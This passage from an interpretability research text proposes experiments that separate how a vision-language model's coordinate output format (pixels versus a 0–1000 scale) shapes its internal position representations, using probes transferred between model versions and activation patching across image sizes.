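To isolate the effect of the output format, researchers would have to train the same model several times, changing only the format. They could use either pixels or the 0–1000 scale, and write each in digits or with one added token per value. Comparing these four versions would separate the effect of the coordinate frame from the effect of the spelling. They could then add versions with Shikra's decimals and Kosmos-2's grid cells.

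The starting model shouldn't already be better at one of the formats. Qwen2.5-VL would have an advantage with pixels and Qwen3-VL with the 0–1000 scale, so it would be better to join a vision encoder to a text-only language model, as Wang and colleagues did in one of their tests of the ruler. All versions should get the same images in the same order, and each format needs at least two training runs with different random seeds. If a probe loses as much accuracy when moved between two pixel versions as when moved between a pixel version and a 0–1000 version, the difference in format isn't the cause.

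The images should come in several sizes, so that pixel coordinates and fractions of the image width vary independently. In every version, the researchers would train one probe for each unit at the four sites used in *SpatialProbe* and just before each token of the written coordinate. They would then reuse, translate and retrain these probes in all the other versions.

If the reused probes work at the image tokens and through the middle layers, and fail only in the last layers, the format mainly affects the readout. If reused probes fail early but translated ones work, the versions hold the same information in different directions. If even retrained probes do worse in one version, the format has changed what is linearly readable there.

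Patching would show whether the model uses the position information that the probe decodes. The most informative patch copies an activation between images of different sizes. In the example image, the object's left edge is at 300 pixels, or 268 on the 0–1000 scale. The experiment would copy the activation at the object's name into a run on an image 2240 pixels wide, in which the object is somewhere else, and record the left edge that the model then outputs.

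| Version | If the activation holds pixels | If it holds a share of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Writes pixels | 300 | 600 |
| Writes on the 0–1000 scale | 134 | 268 |

An answer of 600 or 134 would be the clearest result, because the model would have had to convert the copied position using the new image's width. The other two results would be ambiguous. If the pixel version writes 300, it may represent the position in pixels, or the patch may have copied the finished digits, as it did with the color in the late layers of Qwen2-VL-7B. The patch could also copy the old image's width. Repeating the patch at every layer, and copying only the component along the probe's direction, would help rule out these alternatives.

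The amount of training also matters. After a short run, every probe might transfer only because the four versions have barely diverged. Testing the versions at several stages of training would show whether their activations diverge as their boxes become more precise, and whether versions with different formats diverge faster than versions that differ only in random seed.
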